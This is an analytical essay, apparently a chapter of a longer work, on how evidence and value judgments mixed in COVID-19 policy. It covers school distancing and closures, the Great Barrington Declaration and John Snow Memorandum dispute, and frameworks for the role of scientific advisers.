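With pupils six feet apart, eight in each class have nowhere to sit. For every five classes, the school would need two more rooms and two more teachers. If it can't find them, it has to divide each class in two and have the halves attend on alternate days, so every pupil loses half of their time in class. At four and a half feet, the whole class fits. The school therefore switches from half-time to full-time teaching at some distance between the two, although the risk of infection doesn't change as abruptly.

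The risk of infection generally falls with distance but never reaches zero. Anyone who recommends six feet has therefore decided how much risk to accept, and whether that is reasonable depends on what people give up for the last few feet. Shoppers in a supermarket queue give up almost nothing, but pupils in the classroom above lose half their schooling. A health agency that recommends one distance for shops and schools has applied one standard to two decisions with very different consequences, like the laboratory in Jeffrey's vaccine example.

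Distance was also only a rough guide to risk. When the virus lingers in the air, a pupil at the far side of a stuffy room may be in more danger than one sitting close to a friend beside an open window. Once the CDC acknowledged airborne transmission, it had reason to give ventilation more weight and exact distances less. But a superintendent can measure six feet with a tape and tell parents she is following the guidance. Many parents would have taken this to mean that the science required half-empty classrooms.

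Simple rules do have advantages. Most districts had no epidemiologist to advise them, and a vague instruction to keep apart where practical would have led to quarrels among staff. Teachers also had reasons to want a wide margin. In the autumn of 2020 they had no vaccine, and some had serious illnesses or lived with someone who did. By the time the CDC moved to three feet in March 2021, vaccination was under way, which reduced the harm a mistake might do them. The CDC could have kept a simple default and still explained what it expected to happen at three feet, so that districts with small classrooms could decide whether the extra protection was worth the lost lessons.

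### Who reopened, and why

American schools stayed closed longer than those in much of Europe, but the length varied widely between districts. Many taught mainly online well into 2021, while others brought pupils back in the autumn of 2020. Districts in Republican areas generally reopened sooner than those in Democratic areas.

Politics clearly had some influence on school closures, especially after Donald Trump demanded in the summer of 2020 that schools reopen, which made reopening look like support for him. But a district's voting record is related to many other things, so it can't show on its own that politics decided the matter and science was an excuse. Democratic districts are more often urban, with crowded buildings and pupils who travel by public transport. Their teachers' unions tend to be stronger, and parents in neighbourhoods that had seen many deaths were often reluctant to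 send their children back. To find out how much politics itself mattered, researchers have to compare districts that vote differently but are alike in these respects and in their infection rates.

If a study found that votes predicted school reopening far better than infections did, that would mean the local state of the epidemic had not determined the decision. The decision could still be legitimate, because school boards are elected, and a board whose voters care more about avoiding infection than about in-person lessons may reasonably act on that. But the board can't honestly tell parents who disagree that it based the decision on infection figures alone.

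A smaller decision in the United Kingdom that autumn shows the difference between values and evidence. England's "rule of six" limited most social gatherings to six people. Scotland exempted children under 12 from its version, and Wales had already exempted those under 11 from social distancing, but England had no age exemption. Hallett reports that Patrick Vallance noted on 15 October that SAGE was "pushing" for an exemption for children. Four days earlier, Helen Whately, a health minister, had told Matt Hancock, the health secretary, in a message that there was no "robust rationale" for including them. Hancock replied that Downing Street didn't want to consider an exemption.

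Simon Ridley, who worked on the government's Covid-19 Taskforce, later said that England had refused the exemption for "clarity and simplicity". That is a respectable reason, because a rule has little effect if people can't remember it. But the refusal meant that a family with two parents and three children could meet only one grandparent, and the government chose this even though its scientists leaned towards the exemption.

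### England's reversal in January 2021

On 4 January 2021, many primary pupils in England went back to school after the Christmas holidays. That evening, Johnson announced that schools would close the next day. The virus had not changed during the day, so parents had good reason to wonder why schools that had been safe that morning were now unsafe.

Gavin Williamson, who was education secretary at the time, and Hancock each defended the position of his old department to the Inquiry. In written evidence described in *Williamson* (Tes, 2023), Williamson called the January 2021 closure a "panic decision" and "wrong", and said that the government should have got children back sooner. He also disagreed with imposing distancing rules in schools. According to Tes, Hancock said that acting sooner in September 2020 might have avoided the need to close schools, but that cases were so high by January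 that the government "had to" close them.

Hancock had some evidence for his position. England had kept its schools open during the November lockdown, and he said that R fell below 1 except where the new Kent variant, later called Alpha, was spreading. Suppose, using invented figures, that R for the older virus was 0.9 under those restrictions and that the variant spread 50% more easily. R for the variant would then be 1.35, and the government would need to cut it by 26% to stop the epidemic growing. Closing schools, at the 15% reduction assumed earlier, would lower it only to about 1.15. A country that had controlled the virus with open schools in November might therefore have to close them in January and take other measures too.

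Vaccines had also changed the trade-off. In the spring of 2020 nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive, so restrictions might only postpone infections until they were lifted. By January 2021 the vaccination programme had begun, and delaying an infection by a few weeks might prevent it or make it much less harmful. Eight weeks of closure could therefore save more lives than in 2020. But the government had also seen what long closures did to children, so it could no longer claim to be surprised by the harm.

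The January closure looks easier to defend than Williamson allows, but only as a response to the position the government had put itself in. Hallett blames another failure to take swift and decisive action, and notes that the four governments kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas while cases grew rapidly. A minister who says there is no alternative may have spent months letting the alternatives lapse. In September, ministers could still have chosen between restricting adults' social lives and risking a school closure in the winter, but hardly anyone described the choice to the public in those terms.

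### The Inquiry's recommendation on children

None of the UK's four governments made a detailed assessment of the effects on children before closing schools in March 2020. The UK government analysed the equality implications of its emergency legislation only at a high level. Johnson said he was given no equality impact assessments when he decided on restrictions. Swinney told the Inquiry that the Scottish Government had neither the time nor the opportunity for one. Karen Pearson, a senior official in Northern Ireland, thought her own office "should have found a way to make time".

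Hallett recommended that the UK government make child rights impact assessments a legal requirement in England. Officials use these assessments to work out how a proposed decision would affect children, so that ministers can see the harm and look for ways to reduce it. Hallett accepted that there may have been no time for this in the first days of the crisis, but said that governments could and should have commissioned assessments earlier, or as soon as circumstances allowed. An assessment can't determine whether closing schools is worth it, but it can make it harder for ministers to overlook the harm to children when they decide.

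In March 2026 the government declined to make the assessments compulsory. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), it agreed that children's rights matter in policy-making and promised to promote voluntary use of the assessments. But it doubted that compulsion would lead to better outcomes, and warned that a compulsory assessment could become a "mechanical recitation of points". It also cited Hallett's own remark that many decision-makers might have felt they had too little time.

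That last argument is weak. Hallett says in her next sentence that they could and should have commissioned assessments anyway, but the Cabinet Office leaves this out. Lack of time might excuse the government in March 2020, but not ten months later, when it was deciding whether to close schools again.

The doubt about compulsion is more reasonable, because Wales had already tried something similar. Since 2011 Welsh ministers have had a legal duty to take account of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and they had a procedure for assessing decisions against it. They still closed schools without an assessment, and carried out no impact assessments of any kind until two months after lockdown began. Just for Kids Law's *Government Rejects Covid Inquiry Recommendation on Statutory Child Rights Impact Assessments* says that statutory assessments would have helped prevent the harm to children,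 but the Welsh case suggests that ministers in a panic will ignore such a duty.

The voluntary approach has a poor record too. The Department for Education produced a template for these assessments in 2018, but nobody used it before closing England's schools. Wales did at least exempt younger children from distancing that summer, and Hallett thinks a similar process in England might have led to better outcomes. A legal duty with a deadline, such as requiring ministers to publish an assessment within four weeks of an emergency closure, would answer the objection about time and be harder to forget.

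The government says it will consider the Inquiry's separate report on children and young people before strengthening its plans. The Inquiry has not yet published that report. Its seventh report, the *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), came out in November 2026, and *Inquiry sets out 2026 schedule* puts the report on children in 2027, seven years after the first closure.

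## The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

In October 2020, when infections were rising again in Europe and no vaccine was available yet, two groups of scientists published opposing statements on how to get through the rest of the pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration called for lifting restrictions on people at low risk from the virus, while the John Snow Memorandum called for suppressing the virus in the whole population. Both groups claimed the support of science and collected signatures.

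### The Declaration

Three academics signed the Declaration on 4 October in Great Barrington, Massachusetts: Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician at Harvard; Sunetra Gupta, an epidemiologist at Oxford; and Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist at Stanford. They were at a meeting hosted by the American Institute for Economic Research, a libertarian think tank, to discuss what the institute called the "unprecedented use of state compulsion" against the virus.

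The Great Barrington Declaration is about a page long, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published it among its evidence. It introduced its writers as "infectious disease epidemiologists and public health scientists" and warned that lockdowns were reducing childhood vaccinations and cancer screening, and that the working class and the young were suffering most. It called keeping students out of school "a grave injustice".

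The Great Barrington Declaration proposed focused protection. People at minimal risk of death would return to normal life immediately and build up immunity by catching the virus, while society protected those at highest risk. Nursing homes would use staff who were already immune and frequently test everyone else who came in. Retired people would have groceries delivered and meet their families outdoors when possible. Schools, restaurants and workplaces would open, and people at higher risk could join in if they wished. The goal was to minimise deaths and social harm until the population reached herd immunity, when enough people are immune to stop an outbreak from growing.

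In the simplest model, the share of people who must be immune is 1 − 1/R0. With Report 9's R0 of 2.4, that is about 58% of the population. If a country successfully shields a fifth of its people, about 73% of the others must become immune to reach that total. If it has to shield 30%, the figure is 83%. The real threshold may be lower, because the model assumes that everyone mixes evenly, but shielding more people still raises the share of the others who have to catch the virus.

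### The Memorandum

The reply, the John Snow Memorandum, is named after the Victorian doctor who traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump. *The Lancet* published it on 15 October as a letter, *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Alwan, Burgess and colleagues, 2020). Deepti Gurdasani of Queen Mary University of London coordinated it, and 80 researchers signed it, according to the university's *Herd immunity in Covid-19 control is a dangerous fallacy*.

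In the John Snow Memorandum, Alwan and colleagues called the herd immunity approach "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They expected an uncontrolled outbreak among younger people to reach the vulnerable and overwhelm hospitals. They wanted governments to keep some restrictions in the short term, support people financially, and build up testing, contact tracing and isolation. The aim was to keep infections low until vaccines arrived, which they expected "within the coming months".

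Opponents often made each proposal sound more extreme than it was. The Memorandum proposed short-term restrictions to prevent future lockdowns, and Dominic Pimenta, who signed it, called lockdowns a last resort. Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) at the time and strongly opposed the Declaration, later said that "let it rip" was too strong a description of it, though "in that zone". Both groups wanted extra protection for vulnerable people, so they did not disagree about testing nursing home staff. It is unclear how far they disagreed about schools, because the Memorandum never mentions them.

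### The factual disagreements

| Question | Declaration | Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Can a country shield vulnerable people while the virus spreads among everyone else? | Yes, public health professionals are capable of it | No, experience in many countries shows that it is not feasible |
| Who is vulnerable? | Mainly the old and infirm, who are over a thousand times more likely to die than the young | As much as 30% of the population in some regions, and hard to define |
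| How long does immunity last? | No duration given, but all populations will eventually reach herd immunity | Unclear, with no evidence that it lasts |
| How common is lasting illness? | Not mentioned | No figure given, but it can affect young, healthy people |
| What is causing the wider harm to health and incomes? | Lockdown policies | Lockdowns, but often more so where governments failed to set up good control systems |
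| Can a country afford to wait for a vaccine? | No, waiting will cause irreparable damage | Yes, because vaccines are months away |

Neither group gave readers much evidence on the most important question, which was about shielding. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya wrote that public health professionals could implement a "comprehensive and detailed list of measures", including some for multigenerational households, but the Declaration does not contain the list. Alwan and colleagues appealed to "empirical evidence from many countries" that outbreaks cannot be confined to one part of society, but cited no study for it.

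Both groups also sounded too certain about immunity. The John Snow Memorandum first said it was unclear how long immunity lasted, then said there was "no evidence for lasting protective immunity". Scientists had known of the virus for less than a year, so nobody could yet have evidence that immunity lasted several years. Many readers probably took the second statement to mean that immunity fades quickly, which is a different claim.

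Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya wrote that "we know" all populations will eventually reach herd immunity, which they defined as the point at which the rate of new infections is stable. But the rate could also stabilize if the virus reinfected people every few years, and vulnerable people would still be in danger. So their claim, even if true, does not establish that herd immunity would protect the vulnerable in the way their plan required.

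### The value disagreements

Other parts of the dispute would remain even if researchers could fill in every row of the table:

- How much freedom, schooling and income should people give up to prevent a death?
- Is it fair to restrict the young mainly to protect the old, or to isolate the old so that the young can live normally?
- When the facts are uncertain, which mistake should a government try hardest to avoid?

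Neither statement answers the first question, and neither contains the word "liberty" or "freedom", although AIER had framed the meeting around compulsion. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya argued that lockdowns would cause more deaths in the years to come. Alwan and colleagues argued that protecting the economy was "inextricably tied" to controlling the virus. Each group therefore presented its policy as better for both health and livelihoods. If either was right, there was little trade-off between the two, so nobody had to say how much preventing a death was worth.

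Both groups also claimed to side with the disadvantaged. The Declaration warns of harm to the working class, and the Memorandum warns of deepening existing inequalities. They disagreed more clearly about age. In *Covid Heterodoxy in Three Layers*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2021) opposed school closures because "young people are being made to pay too high a price." Researchers can measure the harm to young people, but calling it "too high a price" is a value judgment.

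The John Snow Memorandum and the Great Barrington Declaration both urged caution, but about different dangers. The memorandum warned against risking lives by relying on immunity that might fade, while the declaration warned against continuing restrictions that might do permanent damage. A principle of caution could not settle the dispute, because someone first had to decide which danger called for more caution.

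The two kinds of disagreement sometimes appear in the same sentence. Alwan and colleagues called isolating large numbers of people for a long time "practically impossible and highly unethical". Better planning might someday overcome the practical objection, but it may not overcome the ethical one. To answer the Memorandum, a government would need to know how much of the objection would remain if shielding worked.

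### Was it really a dispute about values?

Angeli, Camporesi and Dal Fabbro (2021) argue in *The COVID-19 wicked problem in public health ethics* that the two sides had the same evidence but weighed utility (here meaning population health), liberty and equity differently. They describe the polarization as "only apparently" based on disagreements about evidence.

Their own paper gives a reason to doubt this. They say focused protection is impractical in countries such as Italy, where grandparents often look after grandchildren and may live with them. That is a factual claim about shielding, close to the Memorandum's main objection. They also read the Memorandum as concluding that everyone is equally at risk, but Alwan and colleagues had put the vulnerable at up to 30% of the population in some regions.

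A hypothetical country of 10 million people shows how much of the dispute the facts could settle. Two million of its people are vulnerable, 3% of those who catch the virus die, and a vaccine is six months away. Suppression restricts everyone until then and prevents almost all the deaths. Focused protection restricts only the vulnerable, so it spares the other 8 million people half a year of restrictions each, or 4 million person-years in total.

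If shielding works well and only one vulnerable person in 30 catches the virus, focused protection results in 2,000 deaths. If it works badly and one in three catches it, 20,000 die. Suppression therefore imposes 2,000 person-years of restrictions for each death it averts in the first case, and 200 in the second.

Suppose everyone agrees that averting a typical death saves ten years of life. They may still disagree about how bad the restrictions are.

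| A year of restrictions is as bad as losing | Choice if shielding works well | Choice if shielding works badly |
|---|---|---|
| A day of life | Suppression | Suppression |
| A week of life | Focused protection | Suppression |
| A month of life | Focused protection | Focused protection |

For someone who considers a year of restrictions as bad as losing a week of life, the restrictions needed to avert one death are as bad as losing 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years, if shielding works well. If it works badly, they are as bad as losing 200 weeks, or about 4 years. As in the school district example, better evidence could settle some disagreements but not others. Someone who considers the year of restrictions as bad as losing a day would choose differently from someone who considers it as bad as losing a month, however well shielding worked.

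The choice also depends on when a vaccine arrives. If it were three years away instead of six months, suppression would impose six times as many restrictions for each death averted, and the person who compares those restrictions to a lost week would choose focused protection even if shielding worked badly. Rudan (2021) similarly wrote in *The COVID-19 pandemic* that the conflict between the two camps would have become more important if the world had faced two or three more years without a vaccine. Lasting illness among the young would count against focused protection, and so would immunity that faded within months, since vulnerable people might then have to isolate indefinitely.

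Agreement on the facts would therefore have settled much of the dispute over letting the virus spread. Few people who shared the Declaration's stated goal of minimising deaths could have supported its plan if they had accepted that shielding would fail. The Memorandum would have lost most of its case against the plan if everyone had agreed that shielding would work, that immunity would last and that lasting illness was rare.

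People would still have disagreed about whether a modest reduction in deaths justified closing restaurants or classrooms, and whether low-risk adults should be ordered to stay at home for the sake of others. Some would also have objected to isolating the old for months, however well it worked. Angeli and colleagues are right that values divided the two sides, but wrong to treat the factual dispute as only apparent.

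### Collins's email

On 8 October 2020 Collins emailed Anthony Fauci and two other colleagues about a proposal from "three fringe epidemiologists" who had met the health secretary, Alex Azar. He called for "a quick and devastating published takedown of its premises" and asked whether one was under way. AIER later obtained the email through a freedom of information request.

In a transcribed interview with congressional investigators, Collins said he had expected the proposal to cause tens of thousands of deaths, and that it had reached a cabinet member within 24 hours, before scientists could debate it (House Oversight Committee, 2024). He denied instructing anyone at the NIH to write a rebuttal. He said that he had used "fringe" to mean the proposal, not the people, though the email does not read that way. He had also told the *Washington Post* at the time that this was "a fringe component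 of epidemiology" and "not mainstream science", as quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *JAMA promotes the false equivalence of focused protection*.

The physician Vinay Prasad accused Collins of shutting down a dialogue the country needed, and said that Collins's job did not make him "the Pope for all scientists". A writer for Science-Based Medicine replied that Collins had only called, in a private email, for a takedown of the Declaration's premises. The defence is stronger on this point, because scientists publish rebuttals all the time, and if Collins was right about the likely deaths, he had good reason to want one quickly.

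The word "fringe" is harder to defend. If most epidemiologists reject a proposal because they think it will not work, others have good reason to doubt it. But they might also reject it because they care more about preventing infections than about keeping restaurants open, and their opinion on that question counts no more than anyone else's. Epidemiologists could show that shielding was impractical without showing that a parent was wrong to put schooling first.

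Bhattacharya now has Collins's old job. *The Vindicated Professor* (Hart, 2026) reports that he testified to the Senate as NIH director in February 2026. A political appointment is not evidence about whether shielding would have worked, though the article's title presents his as vindication.

### Counting signatures

Anyone could sign the Declaration online by entering a name, postcode and email address and choosing a category, such as "concerned citizen" or "medical practitioner". Almost 6,300 medical practitioners and public health scientists had signed by 7 October, according to The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020). By November 2021 the site listed 15,019 scientists, 44,541 practitioners and 811,461 concerned citizens, who made up 93% of the total. The Memorandum's site listed about 4,200 names.

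These figures come from *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow*, by the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis. He found that the Declaration's site gave detailed names and affiliations for only 443 of its scientists. But even perfectly checked lists would not show which side most experts took, because nobody knows how many saw each statement and declined to sign. Another article from Science-Based Medicine compares the Declaration to an old tobacco advertisement that claimed the support of 113,597 doctors. A long list can make a small minority look large. To find out what most epidemiologists thought, someone would have had to survey a random sample of them.

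Ioannidis tried to test whether the Declaration was a fringe view by checking how often other researchers cited its main signatories. He classed 21 of the Declaration's 47 main signatories (45%) and 15 of the Memorandum's 34 (44%) as top-cited scientists. The gap was wider for citations over a whole career, at 43% against 32%, but with so few people it could easily have arisen by chance. AIER quoted his statement that the percentage was "modestly higher" for the Declaration but left out the rest of the sentence, where he wrote that the difference was "not beyond chance".

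Ioannidis also compared the signatories' Twitter followings using the "Kardashian index". The blogger Orac (2022) says in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian and critics of the Great Barrington* that the index was always meant as satire. A bigger problem is that citations show a scientist's influence within their field, whatever that field is. The Declaration's top-cited signatories included specialists in geography, meteorology and philosophy. Michael Levitt, the Nobel laureate whose signature Collins had noticed, won his prize for chemistry.

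Two days before the three scientists signed the Declaration, Ioannidis (2020) argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* that the number of signatories should not decide scientific truth, though he thought petitions had a clear role in questions of ethics. By that standard, 800,000 citizens' signatures are some evidence that many people thought the restrictions did too much harm, but not evidence about how long immunity lasts.

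The Memorandum's supporters relied more on the word "consensus". The letter's title, *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic: we need to act now*, combines the belief reading of "trust the science" with the policy reading. The early paragraphs present findings that most experts accepted, such as that distancing reduces transmission. Near the end, Alwan and colleagues wrote that the evidence was "very clear" that controlling community spread was the best way to protect societies and economies. Calling it the "best" way depends on a bridge premise, as "viable" does in Report 9.

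Pimenta wrote that the science was not really divided and called the divide "manufactured". Yet LaRock (2021), in *The Politics of Scientific Consensus*, observed that Americans, including scientists, had reached no consensus on how to fight the pandemic. These claims are compatible if Pimenta was talking about how the virus behaves and LaRock about how to respond to it.

### What the scientific framing leaves out

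The statement that the science was not divided would not have answered someone who supported the Declaration because she thought children were giving up too much. Her opponents could have argued that the sacrifice was fair, or that children would suffer more if hospitals filled up. Instead, like the school board member who hears that "the science says close", she was left having to argue against the science.

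Compromises also get less attention. A government could have opened schools, kept some restrictions on adults and spent heavily on shielding. Godfrey-Smith wanted open schools and far fewer restrictions, but thought brief "resets" might sometimes help. Positions like his may suit what many people value, but they look confused if the question is which of two statements the science supports.

Research on the factual questions suffers too, because researchers have a reason to hesitate before publishing. One who finds that shielding works better than expected may look like an ally of the Declaration, and one who finds the opposite may look like a defender of lockdown. In a 2021 article on science and COVID-19, Griffin Trotter, an emeritus professor at Saint Louis University, argues that science has authority among people with different politics because it is neutral on fundamental moral questions,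 and that it loses this authority when scientists allow partisan bias into it. Collins has since spoken about the blind spots of public health advisers like himself.

Some scientists would say this account is too generous to the Declaration. In *Covid-19 and the new merchants of doubt*, Gorski and Yamey (2021) ask how scientists can push back against "science denialist campaigns". Yamey also co-wrote the Memorandum. In their view, calling the dispute a matter of values could let people excuse false claims as a difference of opinion.

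That would be a serious mistake, but separating facts from values makes it harder to make. Concern for children does not make shielding work, and an advocate who says it will work should give the public evidence. If she is wrong, her values make the error worse, because she may believe, for example, that she is accepting 2,000 deaths for the sake of normal life when she is accepting 20,000. A real disagreement about values also does not mean that the two sides' factual claims are equally good.

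In *COVID-19*, the Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme gave both a value judgment and a prediction as reasons for co-signing the Declaration. He called it more compassionate and just, and he believed that a vaccine would come too late to prevent enormous harms. A critic could have asked him what he would recommend if a vaccine were six months away, and asked Alwan and colleagues what they would recommend if shielding worked. Anyone whose recommendation would stay the same is basing it on something other than that fact, and should say what it is.

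## What scientific advisers should recommend

The scientists who signed the Declaration and the Memorandum were free to recommend whatever they liked. A scientist advising a government is in a harder position. If she recommends a policy, her own values may settle a question on which she has no special authority, but if she only describes the evidence, ministers may misunderstand it and act too late.

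### Pielke's four roles

In his book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that an expert can take. His *Making sense of science in policy and politics* summarises them. Here is how each role might look to the hypothetical school board.

| Role | What the expert does | What the school board gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research without concern for its use | A journal article on how children spread the virus |
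| Science arbiter | Answers the factual questions that decision-makers ask | "Closing for 8 weeks would avert about 4 deaths" |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one option | "Close for 8 weeks" |
| Honest broker | Sets out the options, and sometimes adds to them | The likely effects of closing for 0, 3 and 8 weeks |

The arbiter and the honest broker both leave the choice to the board, but the arbiter answers only what the board asks. If nobody asks about closing for 3 weeks, she won't bring it up. Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites, which show people where they could go without recommending a destination. He considers advocates essential to a healthy democracy too.

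The right role for a scientific adviser depends on how widely people share the relevant values and how certain the facts are. Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) retells Pielke's two extreme cases. When a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so an expert who knows where it is heading and how safe the basement is can more or less settle what to do. Disagreements about abortion are mostly about values, and research won't settle them. Pure scientists and arbiters suit problems like the tornado. Pielke thinks scientists should either advocate or broker when the facts are uncertain and people dispute the values, according to *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans*, an essay from 4S, a society for the social study of science.

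The pandemic was most like a tornado in mid-March 2020, when nearly everyone wanted to stop hospitals from collapsing. By the autumn people were arguing over classrooms and restaurants, which called for a different kind of advice. Somebody has to notice when values come into dispute, and advisers may be slow to notice because people easily overlook a value judgment they agree with. The modellers who called suppression the only "viable" strategy may not have seen that as a value judgment.

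Pielke also describes a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He tells his students to avoid this role. His definition includes politicians, so it fits a minister who has chosen a policy and says he is following the science. It fits less well when experts have misled themselves. Angner thought the Swedish academy's expert group sincerely believed science had settled the question of masks. If so, its members were hiding nothing, but their sincerity did not help their readers. Checking whether a recommendation states its bridge premise is more useful than guessing at its writers' motives.

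### Birch's light and heavy advice

Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, classifies advice rather than advisers. "Normatively light" advice describes the probable effects of different actions, or identifies measures that would serve a given goal, without endorsing a course of action. "Normatively heavy" advice endorses one. Light advice still involves some value judgments, such as which options to mention, but it leaves the largest ones to ministers.

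Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks advisers should normally avoid telling ministers which policy to choose, because such advice creates what he calls an accountability gap. Advisers who tell ministers to close schools have judged that overwhelmed hospitals are worse than months of lost schooling. Voters can remove only the ministers, who can say they trusted their advisers, so nobody has to defend that value judgment in public.

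Birch makes an exception for grave emergencies. Advisers may recommend a specific policy if they justifiably believe it is the best way to avert a terrible outcome, if a neutral list of options would not reliably lead ministers to choose it, and if the outcome would be catastrophic enough to override the normal duty to keep decisions accountable. He thinks the advice to suppress the virus in mid-March 2020 met all three conditions.

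### What SAGE recommended

Officially, SAGE gave light advice. Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee in March 2020 that SAGE "does not recommend policy", as Birch notes. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023), Stuart Wainwright, a former director of the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), says ministers should make the choices because the choices should reflect how society feels. The documents Birch examined are less consistent.

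| Date in 2020 | SAGE's wording | What it endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February (draft) | Whether to start with strict or mild measures is "a political decision" | Nothing |
| 5 March | "The science supports" isolating cases and their families, and later vulnerable people | A limited set of measures |
| 16 March | "Clear evidence to support additional social distancing measures" | More distancing, of no specified kind |
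| 18 March | Evidence "now supports implementing school closures on a national level" | Closing schools |
| 21 September | A shortlist of five measures, with a warning that cases would keep rising without a package | Strong action, but no particular package |

Birch places the phrase "the science supports", which appears in SAGE's minutes, on the border between light and heavy advice. Scientists can show that isolating families lowers the peak of an epidemic, but recommending isolation also requires a premise that links this finding to what should be done. The minutes therefore blurred advice and policy in much the same way as the ministers' slogan. In SAGE's defence, its secretariat wrote the minutes within hours, for officials who could ask for clarification.

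The February draft has the opposite fault, because it calls a partly scientific question entirely political. Whether to begin with strict or mild measures depends on how people value liberty and safety, but also on which order works better against the virus. Birch calls this a mixed judgment. SAGE could have estimated the effects of each order and left ministers to weigh them, but instead it left ministers to judge the epidemiology as well.

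### Independent SAGE, Fauci and the protest letter

In the spring of 2020 David King, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, convened a rival group called Independent SAGE. According to Hallett, the psychologist Susan Michie said its main purpose was to respond to the secrecy around SAGE's membership, minutes and reports. The group held its discussions in public. It also became an issue advocate, and that summer called for a "Zero Covid" policy of eliminating the virus from the country.

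Pielke's scheme allows for a group like Independent SAGE. According to a review in American Scientist, the scheme draws on two views of democracy. In the first, associated with James Madison, scientists argue for what they want like any other interest group. In the second, associated with the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts clarify the options so that others can choose. Independent SAGE suits the first view, since anyone who disliked its proposals could argue back in public. Official advisers, who speak to ministers in private, have more reason to follow the second. But Independent SAGE's name was unfortunate, because two bodies called SAGE seemed to be disagreeing about the evidence, and the shared name obscured the fact that they also had different jobs.

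In the United States, Anthony Fauci had several of these roles at once. In May 2020 he told a Senate committee that he gave advice about public health and not about the economy, as an arbiter would. But he also went on television and told the public what to do. If Mills is right about masks, Fauci's advice in March 2020 was close to stealth advocacy, because he told people that masks were of little use when officials also wanted to save them for health workers. His claim in 2021 that the Biden administration's policy was "all science" is a clearer case. Pielke thinks one person can rarely be an arbiter or an honest broker on contentious issues, and recommends leaving both roles to committees.

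The US health professionals who signed the open letter supporting the George Floyd protests called racism itself a lethal threat to public health, and said that their support did not extend to protests against stay-at-home orders. This was issue advocacy, and they stated its conclusion openly.

The signatories' expertise did not cover their whole argument, though. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a march will lead to, but knows no more than anyone else about which causes justify them. By describing racism as a public health problem, the signatories made a judgment about justice sound like a medical one. Racism does damage people's health, but nobody could calculate whether a few weeks of marches would reduce that damage enough to outweigh the infections. The signatories could have said that the marches were risky and that, as citizens, they thought the cause was worth the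 risk.

### Advice about only one harm

In its closing submission to the Inquiry, GO-Science said that SAGE's role was to advise decision-makers, not to tell them what to do. The office called the mantra of "following the science" "unhelpful" insofar as it obscured that distinction. It added that ministers also received economic, legal and ethical advice, and that balancing it all was their job.

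This division of labour is sensible, but it works only if the other advice is good enough to weigh against the science. The school district example, with the same figures as before, shows what happens when it isn't.

| Length of closure | Deaths averted | Pupil-weeks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 weeks | 3 | 30,000 |
| 8 weeks | 4 | 80,000 |

An epidemiologist asked only about deaths will report the middle column, where 8 weeks looks best, and a head teacher asked only about schooling will report the last column, where staying open looks best. Neither has recommended a policy, but if the board consults only the epidemiologist, and she stands beside the chair while he announces an 8-week closure, parents will assume that she recommended it. A board that has both columns can see that the first 3 weeks of closure lose 10,000 pupil-weeks of schooling for each death averted, and that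 the next 5 weeks lose 50,000 for each further death averted.

Angela McLean, who later succeeded Vallance as the government's chief scientist, told the Inquiry that the televised briefings had encouraged this kind of misunderstanding because nobody there represented the other evidence.

In 2023 Francis Collins, a former director of the NIH, described the same narrowness in public health officials, including himself. He said they attach infinite value to stopping a disease and saving a life, and zero value to whether this disrupts people's lives, ruins the economy or keeps children out of school. He called this a mistake. In the district's terms, this is an infinite λ, which would make the board choose 8 weeks even if the extra 5 meant losing millions of pupil-weeks.

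Collins was speaking with hindsight about a habit of mind, and probably exaggerating, so his remark doesn't show how officials made any particular decision. SAGE's advice in early March 2020 is consistent with his remark, even though it opposed the strictest measures. As Birch reconstructs it, SAGE's main reason was that suppressing the virus in spring would lead to a worse epidemic in autumn, so the advisers were still weighing illness and death in one season against illness and death in another.

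### What ministers did not provide

Ministers had not told SAGE clearly what they wanted to achieve, and Hallett adds that they had not stated their "red lines" either. In Wales, Robert Hoyle, a government scientist, asked at his first meeting of the advisory group what the strategy was. The answer was essentially to reduce harm, and the strategy never became clearer to him. Closing a school reduces one harm and increases another, so a modeller learns very little from that answer.

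John Edmunds, the modeller who had doubted that politicians would accept a lockdown, said Whitty and Vallance were "scrupulous" about not telling SAGE what ministers discussed. Hallett thinks this protected the scientists' independence, but it also left them guessing about what ministers would consider. James Rubin, who chaired SAGE's behavioural science group, said its advice often seemed to "disappear into a black hole". Whitty told the Inquiry that a central clearing house should have sorted the government's requests from early on, and that SAGE should always have said which findings it held with high confidence and which with low.

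Ministers can also interfere too much. Birch describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" that officials and scientists drew up in the summer of 2020 and agreed with ministers. It assumed that in mid-September the government would take unspecified measures that stopped infections from rising, but infections kept rising through October. Ministers could choose to take such measures but could not guarantee that they would work, and a worst-case scenario ought to allow for a government that does too little.

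The lack of economic advice was a larger gap. The government relied on the Treasury, whose chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the Inquiry that it had no "ready-made tool kit" for a pandemic. The Treasury modelled the effects of some individual measures, such as how closing schools would affect parents' ability to work. It did not estimate how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one.

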